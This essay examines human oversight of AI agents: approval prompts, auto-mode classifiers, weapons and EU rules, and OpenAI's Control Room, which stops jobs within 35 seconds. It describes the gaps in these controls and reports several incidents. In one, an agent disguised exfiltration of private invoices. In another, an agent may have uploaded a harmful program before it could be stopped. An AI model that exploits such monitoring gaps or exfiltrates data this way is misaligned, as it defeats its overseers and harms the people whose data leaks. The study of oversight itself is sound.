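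A record of an agent's changes may also help people supervise it. Developers who inspected diffs, which show the lines an agent has changed, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without looking closely at the request. This is only a correlation, and careful developers may simply check both diffs and requests.

Cautious supervision can be enough when stopping a task does little harm. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested people on websites designed to manipulate them. In 14 of 16 tasks, they were less likely to fall for the manipulation when supervising an agent. They often ended the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the full terms and conditions. But they also watched the agent's path so closely that they noticed less of the rest of the page.

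### More work than people can read

Careful review takes time, and agents are adding to the work that needs it. Anthropic reports that among its team and enterprise customers, people who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (sets of proposed changes to a project's code), though some of them may have been more productive to begin with. With larger increases, engineers would soon lack the time to read all the code carefully. If an engineer needs an hour to read a day's code, reading ten times as much at the same speed would take ten hours.

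Agents can write more code than a task needs, so code volume overstates the growth in useful work. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers said that their code was becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain. Reviewers still have to read the unneeded code, and 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up. Most developers said agents had reduced their workload, but 63% found at least five of the survey's ten supervision tasks very or extremely demanding.

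Baumann and colleagues found that in under 20% of coding sessions in February 2026, an agent wrote more than 99% of the code that users kept. That share rose to over 50% in recent months. An automatic scanner found about 3.8 times as many new security weaknesses per line in code from these sessions as in code that people wrote themselves. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from weaker review, since the agents may also have worked on different tasks.

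Companies have responded by having AI do part of the reviewing too. OpenAI reports that its code reviewer comments on 36% of the proposed changes that Codex writes entirely by itself in the cloud, and that 46% of those comments lead the author to change the code. This arrangement resembles sorting by risk, because a person can use the comments to decide where to look.

Auto mode goes further and removes the person from most approvals. Anthropic made it the default for individual and team plans in August 2026. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. By then the user may have seen little of the work, which is the situation Bainbridge warned about. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

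## Should a person carry out, approve or only supervise irreversible AI actions?

Suppose an AI agent finds a customer database that it classifies as obsolete. A person could investigate and type the deletion command. The agent could write the command and wait for someone to approve it. Or the agent could delete the database itself, within limits its owners had set, while someone watched and could stop it. Each arrangement has defenders, but some critics argue that adding a person can make the outcome worse or merely provide someone to blame.

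### A person gives the command

The strongest demand for direct human control comes from the debate over weapons. In its review of US policy, Human Rights Watch (2023) calls human judgment "essential for ensuring compliance with international humanitarian law". That law requires an attacker to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. There is no formula for this comparison, so campaigners want a person to make it and be accountable for the result. Scholars call this "meaningful human control". According to *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), the concept covers both how much influence a person should have over an action and how much cognitive and moral awareness they need.

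A similar argument applies to civilian decisions. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) is mostly critical of human oversight. Green would still leave a decision entirely to people when the algorithm isn't trustworthy and the official must fit vague or conflicting goals to one person's circumstances.

The main objection is that people often decide badly. Green cites evidence that algorithms make some predictions more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants do. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price cite a study of juvenile court judges who gave harsher sentences, on average, in the week after the local university unexpectedly lost a football game. People also work slowly, get tired and cost a lot to train.

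Defenders of human command can reply that they want it only for rare and grave decisions, where the hard part is deciding what ought to happen, and better predictions don't settle that. This is a reasonable reply for a military strike, but it covers few of the things an AI agent does. NASA's manual-control requirement doesn't justify human command over the rest either, because NASA requires only that a crew be able to steer, not that it always do so.

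A command to an AI agent counts as human control only if the person knows what the agent will act on. Someone who tells an agent to "clean up the old data" has ordered a deletion without knowing which records will be lost. To control the deletion, that person has to name the records, or at least know which ones the agent will choose.

### A person approves what the AI has prepared

Having a person approve an AI's actions is meant to combine the machine's speed with the person's knowledge of the situation. Crootof and colleagues describe an ideal in which the algorithm settles easy cases quickly and leaves people time for the hard ones. A LexBlog article (2026) defending human review in legal practice says that accountability, context and ethical reasoning matter in such work. But it also warns that a reviewer may see only a small part of what the AI did, and that organisations tend to cut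 back on review when it slows them down.

Green collected 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and manuals that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms, and sorted them by the kind of oversight they prescribe.

| What the policy asks for | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on "solely" automated decisions | 20 | The EU's data protection law, the GDPR | A token reviewer is enough to avoid the limits |
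| Human discretion | 14 | A Wisconsin court ruling on criminal sentencing | People often override the algorithm when it is right |
| "Meaningful" human involvement | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | Nobody defines "meaningful", and explaining an algorithm's advice can make people trust bad advice more |

In one of his examples, police in London thought a live facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges erred in the other direction by frequently overriding advice to release defendants before trial, and they were often harsher towards Black defendants than white defendants with the same risk score. Studies found that training can reduce but not eliminate people's tendency to defer to a machine.

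Green also finds a contradiction in the Wisconsin ruling. The court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, and upheld one man's sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed it anyway. But there is no reason to consult the program unless it changes some sentences. This problem doesn't arise when a person must approve an AI agent's request to delete a database, because the power to veto is useful even if the person uses it once in a thousand requests.

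Green's more serious point is that governments adopt algorithms because algorithms predict better than people, then ask people to catch the algorithms' mistakes. Whether this problem applies to AI agents depends on the mistake. A reviewer may be unable to tell whether a complicated program is correct, yet know at once that the company still needs the customer records about to be deleted. Green's own evidence also includes a partial success, in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. In the permission experiments on AI agents, volunteers with the best display stopped about three-quarters of the harmful requests.

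Designers may be able to improve approval by first asking the approver for an independent estimate. Green reports that people work better with an algorithm if they make a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. A deletion tool could similarly ask the approver how many records should be deleted before showing the agent's command. If the approver expects 40 and the command would delete 1,200, the software can block the command.

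### The AI acts while people watch

OpenAI has argued for supervision from its own experience. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a model that OpenAI trained for long tasks and let some of its staff use. The model failed in ways that pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added monitoring of whole tasks before restoring limited access. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so developers also need close monitoring, safeguards that can intervene, and the ability to pause a model or roll it back.

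The best argument for supervision is that a monitor that follows the whole task has a chance to notice a harmful plan whose steps each look harmless. An approver judges requests one at a time and may miss such a plan. In one experiment, for example, an agent copied private invoices into an ordinary-looking file and then asked to send it. Supervision also lets an agent take thousands of safe actions without waiting for approval.

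Critics object that a supervisor can't stop an action that is over in milliseconds, and that people are poor at watching for long periods anyway. Supporters reply that prevention comes mostly from the limits placed on the agent. An agent without permission to delete anything can't delete the database, even if its supervisor is inattentive. A person still makes the decision, but earlier and more calmly, when choosing the agent's permissions.

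But limits can also fail, as they did when a configuration mistake connected Claude models to the real internet. A supervisor is unlikely to notice such a failure if they share the mistaken belief that the limits were based on.

Cohen, Babic and Gerke (2023), in *How AI can Learn from the Law*, suggest an even lighter form of supervision, in which human experts review an algorithm's decision only on appeal, because algorithms now make too many decisions for experts to review them all. This saves effort when the affected person notices the mistake and someone can correct it. Green objects that it leaves the work to people whom a decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or money to appeal. After a secret leaks, an appeal can establish fault but can't make anyone forget what they read.

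### When a person makes things worse

Crootof and colleagues call the usual reasoning about human oversight "the MABA-MABA trap", after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". In this reasoning, a policymaker adds a person to make up for an algorithm's inflexibility. But a person and a machine together can have faults that neither has alone. The person may slow the machine down and bias its otherwise consistent decisions, while the machine's pace leaves the person no time to decide carefully.

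The three professors disagree sharply about the merits of human and machine decisions, and they take no position in their article on which should decide. They want lawmakers to regulate the whole system, including its displays, staffing and management, as they already do for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. They also want lawmakers to state the person's role, and they list nine possible roles, including correcting errors, taking over in an emergency, giving reasons for a decision, protecting the dignity of those it affects, and slowing the process down.

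These roles need different arrangements. A 24-hour timer could delay an action more reliably than a bored employee, but a person who is meant to correct errors needs information and time. An approval button with no stated purpose may fill none of these roles.

The nearest person may also take the blame for decisions made elsewhere. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied accidents in complex automated systems and the press coverage that followed. The title compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming that person may protect the technology's reputation "at the expense of the nearest human operator", as a summary by EPIC puts it. American aviation law encourages this, because pilots are legally responsible for a plane even while software is flying it (Slate, *Why do blame humans when automation fails?*, 2016).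 Soviet officials similarly reprimanded the crew of Soyuz 15 for a failure of the automatic system.

Green gives an example from Detroit, where police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "[s]loppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but the chief and the companies that sold the system had more say over whether police used it.

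Cases like these prove that people can blame the wrong person. They can't show how often reviewers prevent harm, because researchers chose them from accidents and don't write case studies about deletions that reviewers refused. Misplaced blame also doesn't justify removing the reviewer, since a legislature could change who is liable instead. Tschider's *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes moving liability from the people in the loop to those outside it, whose choices shaped the product.

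Green doesn't want to remove people either. He proposes "institutional oversight", which would require a government agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its human reviewers can do what it expects of them. The agency would test the arrangement with ordinary volunteers, then with the professionals who would use it, and keep monitoring it once it was in use. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan first.

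It would at least assign the burden of proof correctly. But developers keep replacing their models, and a reviewer who catches one model's mistakes may miss its successor's. Public approval also makes sense for a welfare agency but not for a programmer deleting her own files. Still, a private company could run the same kind of test by planting fake harmful requests among the real ones and counting how many its reviewers refuse.

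### What the rules require

Governments have adopted all these ideas in part, usually in words that leave the hardest question open.

| Rule | Operative words | What it leaves undefined |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | "effectively overseen by natural persons" | How well people must perform for oversight to be effective |
| US directive on autonomous weapons | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Which level suits which weapon |
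| US and Chinese statements of November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | How much of the advice behind the decision may come from AI |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to AI systems classed as high-risk, which include many used in hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output, and stop it with a button or something similar. They must also be aware that people tend to trust machines too much. The article mostly requires supervision, but it requires approval for remote biometric identification, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

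No developer has to comply with Article 14 yet. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists human oversight among the duties that the European Commission proposed to postpone, and the EU has since adopted the delay. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the duties will apply to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 December 2027, 16 months after the original date. For AI in products that already need safety approval, such as machinery, the date is 2 August 2028. Even after these dates, Article 14 will usually not cover an ordinary coding agent that deletes a company's database, because the law classifies systems by their use, not by whether their actions are reversible.

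The GDPR gives people a right to human intervention in some automated decisions. But according to Tech Policy Press, the regulation offers no guidance on how to judge the quality of the human's review.

The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires designers to "allow" commanders and operators to exercise appropriate judgment, which is weaker than requiring a person to approve each use of force. Just Security explains that the Pentagon recognises three levels of autonomy. Semi-autonomous weapons roughly match a person in the loop, operator-supervised weapons match a person on the loop, and autonomous weapons have neither.

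Human Rights Watch criticises the 2023 directive for keeping the ambiguous phrase from its 2012 version. Some flexibility is defensible, since a ship has seconds to respond to incoming missiles and the planners of an air strike may have days. But a phrase that fits both cases gives an inspector little to enforce. Close allies haven't agreed on one formula either, and Australia's coalition partners use three, according to The Cove, an Australian Army site. The directive also excludes "cyberspace capabilities", so it doesn't cover an AI agent that breaks into an enemy's network, which is the kind of military action most like what software agents do today.

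Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Of these rules, this comes closest to requiring direct human command, but it is a political statement, and neither country can check that the other is honouring it. It also covers only the decision itself. A president with ten minutes to respond to a warning from an AI system would still control the decision, but only in the limited sense that Tsibliyev controlled the cargo ship that hit Mir.

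### What a 35-second stop can prevent

Developers combine these approaches. OpenAI wants people to approve a whole training run, but not each action within it. The company's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to document a run's safety before continuing any reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on their most advanced models. Ideally, this document would be a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation, but OpenAI calls this an aspiration.

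OpenAI relies on limits and supervision during training. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training now runs without an internet connection, and that a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet anyway.

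A central system carries out the stop. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that it tracks jobs across the company's research computers and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) describes the steps:

1. A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model at work.
2. If it finds a problem, it alerts staff or pauses the job itself, depending on the risk.
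3. To stop a job, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
4. The next time the job asks the model for output, the software checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't.

Step 4 causes the delay because the software keeps a temporary copy of its permissions and takes up to 35 seconds to detect a change. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until the service returns, much as a Progress cargo ship withdrew when a reading went out of range.

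The 35 seconds start only after someone, or some program, has decided to stop the job. In September 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026), OpenAI's staff had 30 minutes to establish that an alert was a false alarm before they paused the activity. If they used all of that time, the whole delay would be

1,800 s + 35 s = 1,835 s,

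plus the time it took to raise the alert. The technical delay would be less than 2% of the total, and making it instant would hardly matter. Monitors that can pause a job themselves save far more time, at the price of some false alarms.

Even the bare 35 seconds is soon enough only for harm that builds up gradually.

| Action | What can happen in 35 seconds | Is the stop soon enough? |
|---|---|---|
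| A training run that lasts weeks | A tiny part of the run | Yes |
| A break-in that takes hours | A step or two | Yes, if the order comes before the damaging step |
| Copying a 1-terabyte file at 1 gigabit per second | About 4.4 gigabytes (0.4%) get out | Usually |
| Sending a password | The whole message arrives | No |
| Deleting a database | The deletion may finish | Only if a backup survives |

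The second row fits the Claude incidents. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions in a run that lasted between 10 and 34 hours, or about one every 19 to 64 seconds. After a halt order, it could have taken at most two more. But if one of those had uploaded its harmful program to a public library, stopping the model would not have removed the program or prevented other machines from installing it. Control Room cuts off a model's output but doesn't undo what the model has already sent, and a script the model has started might keep running.

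Control Room also covers only OpenAI's research. 凤凰网 reports that the company's public services are designed differently and have their own means of shutting down a model, so the 35-second figure doesn't apply to an agent working for a customer.

Governments are also seeking the power to stop AI models. The Next Web reports that since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. An American bill that would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain incidents was still in committee in September. An official order can stop a dangerous model from being used again, but it takes far longer than 35 seconds, so it can't interrupt a particular action.

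### Where the positions disagree

Some of the disagreement is about facts that a company could check, such as how much time there is. Much of the argument about "speed" confuses how quickly an action finishes with how long it can safely wait. Supervision can work only if people have time to interrupt the action, and approval can work only if the action can wait for their decision. If an action is too fast to interrupt and too urgent to delay, people have to decide beforehand by setting limits.

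Reversibility and the reviewer's competence have to be considered together. Let H be the harm from one bad action, d the cost of wrongly refusing a good one, and r the cost of a review. Take the earlier example, in which 1 request in 200 is harmful and the reviewer stops 76% of harmful requests but refuses 14% of harmless ones. Review is then worthwhile if

(0.005 × 0.76) H > (0.995 × 0.14) d + r, or roughly H > 37d + 263r.

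At the volunteers' rate of 33 seconds per review, 263 reviews take about 2.4 hours. If each wrong refusal wastes five minutes, 37 of them add another 3.1 hours. Approval is therefore worthwhile when a bad action would do more harm than losing about five and a half hours of work. A mistake that a backup can undo in an hour is below that threshold, while the loss of a company's only customer records is far above it. If harmful requests were ten times rarer, the threshold would rise to about 55 hours. Supporters of approval and supporters of supervision could both accept this calculation and disagree only because the first group is thinking of lost records and the second of files that anyone can restore.

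Trust in the system's aims is harder to measure. Someone who expects only honest misunderstandings can let the agent explain its requests and relax oversight as its record improves. Someone who thinks the agent might pursue a wrong aim can't rely much on its explanations or record, and will care more about strict limits on what it can access than about human approval. Better models could widen this disagreement, because they make fewer ordinary mistakes but could do more damage, and hide it better, if their aims were wrong.

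The last disagreement is partly about values. Some people would want a person to answer for a deadly or life-changing decision even if a machine made fewer mistakes. Elish's work doesn't refute this view, but it adds a condition. A person can fairly answer for an action only if they had the information to judge it, the time to think and the freedom to refuse. When an organisation can't provide these, the people who chose the agent, set its permissions and decided how many requests one reviewer must handle should answer for the result.
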